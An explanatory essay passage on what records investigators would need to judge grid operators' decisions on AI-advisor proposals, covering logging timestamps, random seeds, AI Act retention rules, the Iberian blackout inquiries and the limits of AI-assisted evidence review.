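The better policy is to judge a decision by what the operator could have known at the time. For load shedding, that would mean extending the task force's protection to reasoned refusals. It would also mean reviewing some approvals that turned out well, because an operator who approves a plan in three seconds takes the same risk whether the plan is good or bad.

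### What an investigator would need

To judge a decision in this way, an investigator has to reconstruct it. Five kinds of record would do most of the work:

| Record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The data the advisor received, their age, and which equipment it assumed was out of service | Whether the advice was wrong or the data were |
| The version of the software, its settings and any random seed | Whether the same advisor would give the same advice again |
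| Everything it proposed, in the order shown, with any warnings | Whether the operator had a better option or could see the risk |
| What the operator opened, approved, changed or refused, and their phone calls | Whether they checked, and what they knew from other sources |
| When the proposal appeared, when the operator opened and answered it, and the deadline | Whether they had time for a real choice |

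The random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. GridOptions tries many random weightings, so without the seed a second run could produce different plans. A language model's answer can also vary between runs on the same input, so the company should store the answer itself and any calculations the model requested.

A log that records only when a proposal appeared and when it was approved can mislead investigators about how long the operator considered it. Suppose a proposal appears at 14:03:10 and the operator approves it at 14:06:00. An investigator might infer almost three minutes of thought. If the operator was on the phone and opened the proposal at 14:05:40, they had only 20 seconds to read it. Knowing that, the investigator would draw quite different conclusions about the operator, and about a company that sent the proposal during a call.

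Such detailed records could also make operators worse at their jobs. If managers use them for discipline, operators may leave proposals open for a minute to look careful, or stop saying on recorded lines that they are unsure. Aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than safety investigation, and grid companies could adopt a similar rule.

The AI Act covers part of this list. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For electricity, the Act doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Six months is also short for investigating a major blackout. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout published its final report 11 months after the event. Investigators would normally ask for the logs much sooner, but records of smaller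 errors that only later turn out to matter could already be deleted.

### Whether companies could supply the records

The Iberian investigations give a mixed picture of what records companies can supply. Grid records were good enough to put the collapse in order second by second, although they left some of the lost generation unexplained. EPRI's reviewers had recordings of operators' phone calls but not of what the operators' tools showed. Anyone assessing an AI advisor would need that information, which Red Eléctrica may well hold.

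Unlike conventional software, a learned advisor can change without anyone installing an update. The company therefore has to decide before the first shift what it will store, because nobody can recreate an old version that wasn't kept. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026), a paper published by the engineers' association CIGRE, finds substantial regulatory and technical barriers to using AI in grid control. It proposes specifying requirements first, then developing the system offline, and then running it online under supervision. Record-keeping belongs in the requirements, since a supplier may be unable to add it later.

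American companies are used to producing evidence for regulators, and NERC has considered using AI to review that evidence, with its staff checking whatever the software flags. This would have the same weakness as an alarm filter. If the software missed a pattern of operators approving proposals within seconds, reviewers would see it only if they also read some of the records the software had not flagged.
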